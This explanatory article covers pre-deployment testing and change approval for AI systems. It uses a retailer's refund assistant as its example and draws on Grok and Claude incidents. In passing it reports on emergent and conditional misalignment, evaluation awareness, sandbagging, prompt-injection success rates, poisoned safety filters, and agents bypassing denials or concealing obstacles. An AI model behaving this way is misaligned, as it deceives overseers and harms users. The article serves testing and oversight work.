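# Testing AI systems before release, and the approval of changes

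## What are pre-deployment testing and change-approval gates?

Pre-deployment testing means testing a new or changed AI system before its intended users have access to it. An approval gate is a point in the release process that a change may not pass until someone has reviewed the required evidence and a person or body with authority has approved the change. The tests give reviewers evidence about how the system behaves. Software teams used both practices long before companies sold access to language models, and much of the vocabulary comes from those teams.

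The kinds of harm a team tests for, called harm categories, depend on the system. The developer of a general chatbot may test for advice on self-harm, leaks of private data and help with cyberattacks. A retailer with a support assistant has a different list and may rank wrong refunds high on it.

### Models, systems and the organisations that build them

People often use "model" and "AI system" interchangeably, and official documents do not distinguish them very clearly either. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collects 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model", from research papers, laws and standards. Many of the model definitions describe a model only by its place in a system. The paper proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture needed to run them. A system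 consists of one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these parts. A recital of the EU AI Act makes a similar distinction, requiring further components, such as a user interface, before a model becomes an AI system.

An AI system consists of a model and its instructions, tools, data sources, safeguards and interface. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, changes the model itself. The system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) and any database the system searches for documents are part of the system but not the model. Filters that screen questions or answers are also separate components, although some of them are trained too.

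The same model can behave acceptably in one system and badly in another. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese criminal case in which a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added drew out the behaviour. A fault can also lie in the model itself. When Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over personal data used in training, OpenAI restored the service by adding disclosures, but the data may have remained embedded in the model.

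Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train models and usually sell their own products too. Many more organisations build products on models that someone else trained. These organisations control the system prompt, the tools and the data, but they cannot inspect the training, and a new version from the supplier can change their product even if they alter nothing. HITRUST, an American body that certifies information security, has therefore drafted a requirement for assessors to check that an organisation read the release notes when it upgraded to a newer version of an outside model. Release notes describe only what the supplier thought worth mentioning, so the product's builder still has to test whether the new version works in that product.

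### One change, from proposal to rollback

Suppose a retailer runs a support assistant on a rented model and wants to let the assistant issue refunds of up to $100 without staff involvement. The model stays the same, but the system gains a few lines of instructions and a tool, which is software the model can use to act outside the conversation.

The process begins with a proposal that states what will change, whom it affects, what could go wrong and which results would be good enough. Pass marks belong in the proposal because a team that has already built a feature has a motive to find its results acceptable. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Mibin Boban, 2025), a testing framework for UK government bodies, puts both the risk register and the performance targets in the planning phase.

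The team then freezes a version of the system and tests it. *Evaluate*, part of an Australian government standard, uses the term "formal testing" only for this phase, whose results inform the decision to deploy. If the team keeps editing the instructions during the tests, nobody can tell afterwards which version passed.

Much of this work consists of evaluations, which are repeatable tests that give a model or system inputs and score what it does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides an evaluation into a task, with set inputs and criteria for success; a trial, which is a single attempt at the task; and a grader, which scores the attempt. One of its examples fits the retailer. A frustrated customer wants a refund, and the graders check whether the assistant verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less, resolved the ticket within ten turns and explained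 the outcome clearly. Ordinary code can check most of these from the system's records, but a person or another model has to judge whether the explanation was clear.

Regression tests check whether the change has made worse something that worked before, such as the assistant's ability to trace a late parcel. In red-teaming, people or models deliberately try to make the system behave harmfully, here perhaps by talking it into a refund for goods that nobody bought. Boban adds an operational test of whether staff can override the system, switch it off and reverse what it has done.

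Model developers do similar things on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks for an update to ChatGPT at that time:

- evaluations of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality;
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff judge how the model behaves;
- safety evaluations, with red-teaming for the most capable models and for risky new features;
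- an A/B test, which compares two versions on randomly assigned groups of real users.

The A/B test fits awkwardly in that list because, for the users who receive the new version, deployment has already happened. The safety checks therefore have to come before the A/B test, as they did in OpenAI's sequence.

Testing usually finds problems, and a team can rarely fix them all. A risk assessment records how serious and how likely each one is, what the team did about it, and the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Suppose the red team obtained an undeserved refund in 3 of 200 attempts. Limiting each customer to one automatic refund per month would cap the loss but wouldn't prevent undeserved refunds, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

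In Boban's process, the test report recommends that the organisation proceed, proceed with conditions, or rework the system, but a governance body makes the decision and records it. FINOS's *System Acceptance Testing*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, calls for a documented sign-off by the business owner and others such as the head of risk. By signing, they confirm that the system met its acceptance criteria and that they know which risks and limitations they are accepting. The record should also include the reasons for the decision, as in the AIUC-1 standard's testing requirement, which is reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Conduct pre-deployment testing*.

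Part of a gate can be automated. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) concerns automated tests whose results govern the release of applications built on language models. A blocking evaluation is one that a system must pass before release. Other evaluations only track progress, and a poor score on one of them delays a release only if someone chooses to act on it.

An approved change then goes through a staged rollout, in which a small share of users receives it first and the team widens the release only if monitoring finds no problem. The retailer might begin with 1% of conversations and watch the number of refunds, complaints and cases in which staff step in. If something goes wrong, a rollback returns users to the earlier version. A rollback can take time. When OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025, it first changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and the full rollback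 then took about 24 hours. A rollback also does not recover refunds already paid or undo the effects of advice that a user has already followed. Any repair is also a change, and in Boban's framework a retrained or updated model goes back through testing and sign-off.

### Why testing AI differs from testing ordinary software

Boban's framework gives an example of testing ordinary software. A rule grants a benefit to anyone with an income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000. A tester tries three cases: a person who meets both conditions, a person who fails one, and a person who earns exactly £20,000. The programmer wrote the rule down, each case has one right answer, and the program gives the same answer every time. None of this is true of a language model that answers questions about the same benefit in its own words.

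Software testers use the term "test oracle" for whatever determines whether a test passed. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that language models often lack one because their outputs are open-ended, several replies to the same question can be valid, and the best reply depends on context. A check for exact wording would fail many good answers, so testers have to judge meaning instead, and that judgment can be wrong.

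Outputs also vary between runs. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally picks each token partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which should remove the variation, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still give different answers at that setting. According to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, an account of the company's work, its researchers sent one large model the same request 1,000 times and received 80 different outputs, which matched for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

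The cause is rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because it rounds the sum to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the arithmetic. The resulting tiny differences can change which token the model chooses, so the answer one customer gets can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also lists the number and version of the processors as causes.

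The rate of differing outputs alone doesn't show how much this variation matters. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeatedly gave identical prompts to two small models at temperature zero. GPT-4o mini, one of the two, gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs, but the outputs shared most of their words, with an average overlap score of 0.89 out of 1. Two differently worded answers can both be correct. The variation is more worrying in models that reason at length before they answer, because an early rounding difference can lead to different reasoning and a different conclusion.

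A tester can therefore conclude little from one pass. Anthropic gives the example of an agent (an AI system that acts through tools over many steps) that succeeds in 75% of trials. Its chance of succeeding in three trials in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Over ten trials, the chance falls below 6%. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) points out that comparisons between versions are also less reliable, because traditional regression testing assumes that the old version would give the same output again. If the old version passed 90 of 100 tasks and the new one passes 87, the new version may be worse, or the difference may be due to chance.

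A language model's behaviour is also not written in code as rules, so a tester can't count the rules and report what share of them the tests exercised, as they could with the benefits program. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, note that developers mostly learn the limits of abilities such as multi-step reasoning by trying them out. Tests therefore cover only a sample of the enormous number of possible conversations, and testers have to infer how the model will behave in the rest.

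A change in one place can alter an AI system's behaviour elsewhere, which is the difficulty most relevant to approval gates. *Evaluate* warns that small changes can matter more in an AI system than in other software, and *Statement 30* of the same Australian standard calls traditional regression testing insufficient. It suggests several remedies, including back-to-back testing, which runs the old and new versions on the same historical data and compares the results. Changes that will be combined also need to be tested together, because separate tests do not show how the combined system will behave. OpenAI, for example, has described trying out many minor adjustments to training independently and then merging them into one updated model. Some systems also keep learning from use, so their behaviour can drift without a new release that a gate could stop.

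Conventional software tests remain useful for AI applications. Ma and colleagues divide an application into an outer shell of conventional code, a middle layer that assembles the prompts, and the model at the core. Ordinary tests still work well on the shell, but Ma and colleagues warn that faults can spread between layers, as when a formatting error in the shell produces a faulty prompt and then a strange answer. If the retailer's refund tool itself rejects amounts over $100, a few conventional tests can confirm that the limit works, whereas no number of trials can prove that the assistant will always respect a limit stated only in the system prompt.

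### Three questions to keep apart

A test programme can fail in three quite different ways, and success in one respect says little about the others.

The tests may measure the wrong thing. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends a conversation by saying that it has booked a flight. A grader that checks only the conversation will record a success even if the airline's database has no reservation. Tests can also mark a good solution as a failure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

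Even sound measurements may not predict how a system behaves in use, because real customers ask things that no tester thought of and their conversations run longer than the tests did. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour as a result, according to its press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). This ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness, and it weakens the assumption that a system behaves the same way in testing as it will with customers.

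Finally, an accurate warning is of no use if the release goes ahead regardless. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had used its evaluations of deception and of hallucination (false statements presented as fact) more to track overall progress than to block a launch. A model could therefore be released despite a bad score on those evaluations. OpenAI committed to treating such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch in future.

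## Which changes to an AI system need new testing and review?

A change to any part of an AI system can alter its behaviour, and a new group of users can make existing behaviour harmful. HITRUST's draft requirement is for organisations to document, test and approve changes to the deployed model. A review process limited to those changes would not have covered the instructions that disrupted xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025, or the server faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude that summer.

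### New weights and further training

Further training can have the widest side effects because it changes the numbers the model uses to produce every answer. For example, fine-tuning a model that was trained to refuse harmful requests can weaken those refusals, even when the new examples are harmless.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how fine-tuning affected the safety of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, both long since superseded. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share that scored 5, the most harmful. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, which cost under $0.20, raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. One pass through Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions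 and answers, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%. Safety fell more in some categories, including malware and fraud, than in others. Adding 1,000 safety examples to the Alpaca data reduced the rate only to 22.1%.

Training a model on a narrow task can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained models to write insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming in as many as 50% of cases, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the same effect after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well.

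The effect varies greatly between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. But only two of 12 open models trained on insecure code showed a significant effect in both training runs.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and compared each result with the original model. Their 3,202 test items cover eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They express each shift as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

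shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 60% gives 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. Some of Ministral's bad answers may reflect lost competence, since it also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability. Qwen's shift may have been small because the training method reached too little of its unusual architecture.

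Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed. That is more reassuring than the Alpaca result, but the models, training settings and tests all differ, so a team can't assume that its own harmless data will have no effect.

A single overall score can hide a problem. On average across the eight models, the insecure-code versions scored 0.00 on eight questions that researchers commonly use to detect emergent misalignment, yet Domingues and colleagues measured a shift of 0.18 in discrimination.

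Even a broader test can miss behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answers in a Python template, which resembled the training data. Some models trained on another 10,000 examples of good conversation after the insecure code also passed the standard test and failed with the code-like prompt.

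Tests of whether a system still does its job may miss problems that a change introduces. *SoK* (2025) found that fine-tuning models on text other than code made the programs they wrote less secure, though the programs still worked.

A model with new weights needs the full set of tests, with a separate score for each harm category and some prompts that resemble the new training data in subject and format. Developers should run the tests on the release with all its updates combined, because updates can interact, as they did in GPT-4o in April 2025.

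### System prompts and the changes to Grok

A system prompt takes minutes to edit, and the edit can change how often a model gives harmful answers. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning had a harmfulness rate of 1.8% under one system prompt and 5.5% under another. CyberScoop reported that the security company SplxAI ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against Grok 4 and found the model easy to push into harmful answers when it had no system prompt.

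Grok also replies to posts on the social network X, and xAI has had several problems with its instructions there and elsewhere. In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. They could find it only because xAI let them read the prompt. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee for the change and said the company reverted it once people pointed it out.

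On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of xAI's Grok bot on X without authorisation, and the bot began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI admitted, in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, that the change had circumvented its code review process for prompts. Its systems evidently let a change reach users without that review. The company promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did not name the person responsible or explain how the change got through.

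Less than two months later, Grok's instructions changed again, this time through a code update. On the night of 7 July, xAI updated code upstream of the bot, which added a set of obsolete instructions to the model's input. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and xAI disabled it after about 16 hours. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible. They included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction beginning "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". xAI concluded that such lines had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread when it should have refused.

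xAI did not disclose whether the July code update went through any of its standard tests for a new model. It said it first tests the model alone, then runs end-to-end tests and red-teaming once the model is connected to the bot, with its prompt and tools. Either the tests missed the update's effect or nobody recognised that the update needed them. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, asked the company what safety testing it completes before public updates to Grok.

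Preventing a change like the one in May requires a technical control that blocks unreviewed edits. That control might not have stopped the July change, because a reviewer could have approved the code without seeing the instructions it would add, or could have seen the line about keeping replies engaging and thought it harmless. After any change to the prompt, or to code that assembles it, the team needs to inspect the complete text that the model will receive, then repeat the regression tests and the tests for harms that the new wording could affect. For a bot that replies in public threads, those tests should include threads that already contain abuse.

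### Tools, retrieved data and safeguards

A model with tools can act on a wrong answer. In its model card for Grok 4.20, xAI (2026) reported that the model complied with 0% of harmful requests in ordinary chat (after rounding). On AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks for agents, the violation rate was 30%. On AgentDojo, 33% of prompt injections succeeded. These are instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as an email, and meant to make it act against its user's wishes. The three tests use different tasks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of tools, but a good result in chat doesn't establish how a model will behave as an agent.

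A new tool or a wider permission requires tests for unauthorised actions and prompt injection, and tests of the limits that the tool itself enforces. Changing only a numerical limit requires the same tests. If the retailer raises its automatic refund limit from $100 to $1,000, the assistant may make as many mistakes as before, but each one could cost up to $1,000 instead of $100.

Retrieved data can change an AI system's answers even when the developer hasn't released a new version. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI responded by adjusting the prompts. The model had found relevant pages in both cases, so it could have passed a test that measured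 only search quality.

When a system gains a new source of data, testers need to check for errors, outdated documents, prompt injection and data shown to users who don't have permission to see it. Memory that lasts between conversations also needs tests over several sessions, because a false or malicious entry can affect answers long after the system stores it. An organisation can't approve each change to the web as it can each update to its own database, so for live search it has to test with hostile pages in advance and monitor the system afterwards.

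Loosening a safety filter may let harmful answers through, while tightening it may block a user who describes suicidal thoughts and needs help. After a change to safeguards, testers therefore have to test the whole system again for both errors, including by trying to evade the filter. Retraining a filter can also introduce hidden faults. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an April 2026 study of the conditions under which poisoned training data could give a filter a weakness that red-teaming would miss.

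### Serving software and Anthropic's faults in 2025

Serving software distributes requests among servers, runs the model on its chips and selects each token. Engineers usually change it to make the service faster or cheaper, without meaning to change the answers.

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the software that runs Claude.

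The first appeared on 5 August, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to return to it with the next message. About 30% of people who used the coding tool Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted.

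The second fault came from a configuration error on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

The third fault followed from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In late August they rewrote the token-selection code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. This fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

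Anthropic usually checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to a small "canary" group. The company does not say which of these checks each change received. It admits that its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that went wrong.

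Anthropic responded by adding a check for unexpected characters and developing evaluations that better separate working from broken versions. It also planned to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users. After a serving change, a team therefore needs to test the old and new software back to back, on every type of chip and at realistic loads. If the tests find no difference, the team doesn't need to repeat every test of harmful knowledge, but a fault in a filter or in the handling of the system prompt would require the safety tests as well.

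### Supplier updates, new users and new uses

A supplier's fault can affect a rented model without a new version number or release notes, and the effect can depend on where an organisation rents the model. Misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, but Anthropic puts the peak at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

When a supplier announces a new version, the organisation should run its full product tests and, if the supplier allows it, keep using the old version until the new one passes. To detect unannounced changes, it should run a fixed set of test requests on a schedule. A small set can miss rare faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests independently, a daily run of 100 requests has a roughly 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one affected request, and the answer to that request may still look acceptable. Sticky routing, which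 keeps sending requests from one source to the same servers, makes the odds less predictable because the test requests may all reach healthy servers.

An unchanged system can be unsafe for new users. A reply that an adult recognises as a joke may frighten a child, and an assistant tested in English may respond badly to someone describing a crisis in Welsh. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that rates media for families, found in a risk assessment that Grok produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas even in its "Kids Mode". Before admitting a new group, the organisation has to reconsider which harms matter and test the system with that group's language, questions and vulnerabilities in mind. It has to do the same before putting the system to a new use. If the retailer opens a pharmacy and lets its support assistant answer questions there, its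 old tests on late parcels don't show whether the assistant can safely answer questions about drug interactions.

### Sorting changes into tiers

Running every test after every edit would be expensive and would delay urgent repairs. An organisation can instead sort changes into tiers by four properties: severity (the worst plausible harm), reach (the number of people exposed), reversibility (how quickly and completely it can undo the effects), and novelty (how far the change departs from ones it has tested before).

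One workable rule first assigns a change to a tier by severity, with low in tier 1, medium in tier 2 and high in tier 3. The change then moves up a tier if at least two of the other properties are unfavourable. The examples below apply this rule to the retailer.

| Change | Severity | Reach | Reversibility | Novelty | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a shop's address in the system prompt | Low | All customers | Quick | Familiar | 1 |
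| Change how requests are spread across servers | Low | All customers | Quick | Familiar | 1 |
| Tell the assistant to match each customer's tone | Medium: abusive replies | All customers | Quick | Familiar | 2 |
| Add delivery addresses to the order data it can read, in a small trial | Medium: leaked data | 1% of customers | Leaks are permanent | Familiar | 2 |
| Allow automatic refunds of up to $100 | Medium: lost money | All customers | Payments are hard to recover | New power | 3 |
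| Fine-tune the model on past support chats | Medium: harmful advice | All customers | Quick return to old weights | New | 3 |
| Adopt a supplier's new model version | Medium: harmful advice | All customers | Depends on the supplier | New | 3 |
| Answer medicine questions for pharmacy customers | High: injury or death | Pharmacy customers | Injury may be permanent | New | 3 |

A tier 1 change would need automated regression tests and approval from a second person. For a tier 2 change, the team would add blocking evaluations for the harms it could affect, compare the old and new versions, get approval from someone outside the team and release the change in stages. A tier 3 change would need tests in every relevant harm category, red-teaming and approval from a senior person or body. These tiers are internal, and the legal threshold for a substantial modification may be different.

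### When the tier is wrong

The scheme's weakness is that someone chooses the tier before anyone knows what the change will do. The table puts a routine change to request routing in tier 1, yet such a change multiplied the effects of Anthropic's first fault. The repair that exposed the compiler fault could easily have gone into tier 1 too.

Experts may not foresee which changes are risky. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before the first results on emergent misalignment were published found them highly unexpected. A panel of those experts could reasonably have put fine-tuning on a small set of programming examples in a low tier. Inspecting the training data can also miss problems. In an experiment summarised on Anthropic's blog, training on apparently good reasoning written by a misaligned model passed the misalignment on.

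Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity on test prompts before narrow fine-tuning and used it to predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. A developer with access to the model's internals might use such a prediction to choose a tier. But the result concerns only fine-tuning, and most organisations that rent a model cannot see its internal activity.

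Tiers work better if the first assignment is provisional. Every change, even one in tier 1, can go through the same short set of tests covering all the main harm categories, and an unexpected shift in the results for any category would move the change to a higher tier. Unfamiliar kinds of change would start in a higher tier until the organisation had experience with them. Someone other than the proposer should confirm the tier, because the proposer has an interest in the faster route.

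Even with these precautions, the short tests can miss a fault, as Anthropic's evaluations did. Dubiński and colleagues' models would pass unless someone thought to include code-like prompts. An organisation can estimate how often the short tests miss faults by running the full tier 3 tests on a few randomly chosen tier 1 changes. If those tests keep revealing harmful effects, its rule for tier 1 is too lenient.

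## Which harms should the tests cover?

A team needs a list of harms to test for, even when it runs only the short tests for a minor change. Several organisations have published lists that a team can borrow from, but each list serves a particular purpose, so a system can pass every test based on one list and still cause a harm that appears only on another.

### Four published lists

The broadest list comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* defines twelve risks in its volume on generative AI (AI 600-1, 2024). Five concern what a system produces: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive material; copied intellectual property; and "confabulation", meaning confident falsehoods. The others are leaks of private data,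 harmful bias, weakened information security, large-scale misinformation, unhealthy relations between people and AI systems (such as over-reliance or emotional entanglement), environmental impacts, and outside components that nobody can trace or vet.

NIST meant the list to help organisations of all kinds manage risk, so some entries need an audit instead of a test. Prompting a model won't show how much electricity its training used or whether a supplier obtained its data properly. NIST also limited the list to risks for which it had evidence in 2024, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. None of the twelve entries is specifically about an agent that exceeds its permissions.

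AILuminate is a benchmark, a fixed test that gives different products comparable grades. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, built it for general-purpose chat systems, with versions in English, French and Chinese. Its twelve categories cover violent, nonviolent and sex-related crimes, the sexual exploitation of children, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and suicide, hate, defamation, sexual content, breaches of privacy and of intellectual property, and unsafe specialised advice on elections, money, health or law. According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), the benchmark mainly measures how readily a system gives hazardous answers to malicious or vulnerable users. Each test consists of a single message and reply. Version 1.1 therefore excludes bias and other hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*.

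OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harms, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI uses it to decide which abilities of its own models need special safeguards. The framework has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to realise in the same way without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI is still researching five other areas that do not meet these criteria, including autonomous replication and "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than under real conditions. OpenAI addresses less severe harms through other safety work.

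The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also concentrates on large-scale harm. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to developers of models with "systemic risk" and does not cover AI systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these developers must always assess four risks: CBRN threats, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also work out which other risks their models pose. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the types to consider include risks to public health, fundamental rights and the wellbeing of society.

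OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with the code, covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That threshold is far lower than the one in its *Preparedness Framework*. If an assistant told one customer to take a fatal dose of medicine, the harm would still fall below both thresholds.

A retailer would find little about wrong refunds in any of the four lists. The AIUC-1 standard, reproduced in LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, instead requires each organisation to define risk categories that suit its own product. These categories include unsafe tool calls and answers outside the product's purpose, such as unauthorised health advice. The organisation must test every category before making a change that needs formal approval.

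### How the harms arise

Sorting harms by how they arise helps testers because each group calls for a different kind of test.

In deliberate misuse, the user wants the harmful result. Testers ask for it openly and then in disguise, perhaps as part of a story or with a false claim of authority.

Other users mean no harm but still receive dangerous answers. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for the right dose of a drug. To test for this, a team needs ordinary questions and someone qualified to judge the answers.

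A single answer rarely reveals unfair treatment, so testers have to compare the answers to requests that differ only in, say, the customer's name or dialect. They also have to decide which differences count as harm, and NIST warns that people can disagree about this because it is hard to choose a baseline for the comparison.

An attacker can cause leaks and security failures without ever talking to the assistant, for example by hiding instructions in a product review. Models vary widely in how susceptible they are to this kind of attack, called prompt injection. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results from the security company Gray Swan, whose attackers, with up to 15 attempts, compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

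An agent can also take unauthorised actions when no malicious user or attacker is involved. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests for whether agents bypass explicit denials, conceal obstacles from users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Testers can give an agent an ordinary task, put an obstacle in its way and record what it does. Anthropic separates such failures from harmful compliance, in which a model does something harmful because a user asked.

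Some harms develop over a long conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from Anthropic in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. The questions look harmless one at a time, but together they suggest a romance scam. Anthropic fails the model if any reply in such a conversation is inappropriate. Long conversations can also harm the user through dependence or flattery. OpenAI's tests missed flattery in April 2025.

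The four lists cover these groups very unevenly. In the table below, a dash means that the list names no such harm.

| How the harm arises | NIST | AILuminate | Preparedness Framework | EU code's four named risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, abusive images | Crimes, weapons, hate | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation |
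| Bad answers to people acting in good faith | Confabulation, self-harm advice | Unsafe specialised advice, self-harm | – | – |
| Unfair treatment | Bias | – | – | – |
| Leaks and security failures | Private data, attacks on the system | Private data | – | – |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | – | – | Only as research areas | Loss of control |
| Damage over long conversations | Over-reliance, emotional entanglement | – | – | Manipulation, in part |

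AI self-improvement fits none of the groups. OpenAI tracks it because faster AI research could produce new dangers more quickly than people can detect and control them.

Manipulation is on the EU list, but OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often protects against it better than evaluations before release. This argument is reasonable for influence operations, which may involve many accounts and become visible only in live traffic. It is weaker for manipulation of a single user, which testers can look for in a simulated conversation.

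### Building a coverage table

Each category of harm is too broad to test as a whole, because a system's behaviour can vary with the user's language and the tools available. A coverage table shows which combinations of harm, user, language, conversation length and tools a team has tested.

Suppose the retailer has opened its pharmacy, and the assistant serves customers in English and Spanish. The team has picked six harms, one from each group. With five kinds of user, two languages, short and long conversations, and four tool settings, there are 6 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 480 combinations. The team can cut these to the 24 cells in the table below by pairing each harm with the users most likely to cause or suffer it and the tools most likely to be involved. The figures are invented monthly counts of conversations in which each situation arises, and ticks mark the cells the team chooses to test.

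| Harm | Users | Tools | Severity | English, short | English, long | Spanish, short | Spanish, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for goods never bought | Fraudsters | Refunds | Medium | 300 ✓ | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong dose for a child | Parents | Medicine leaflets | High | 2,000 ✓ | 200 ✓ | 300 ✓ | 40 ✓ |
| Refund refused because of a name or dialect | Minority customers | Refunds | Medium | 900 ✓ | 150 | 600 | 100 |
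| Another customer's address revealed | General customers | Order records | Medium | 5,000 ✓ | 800 | 700 | 100 |
| Order cancelled without permission | General customers | Order records | Low | 5,000 ✓ | 800 | 700 | 100 |
| Encouragement of suicidal thoughts | Customers in distress | None | High | 20 ✓ | 10 ✓ | 3 ✓ | 2 ✓ |

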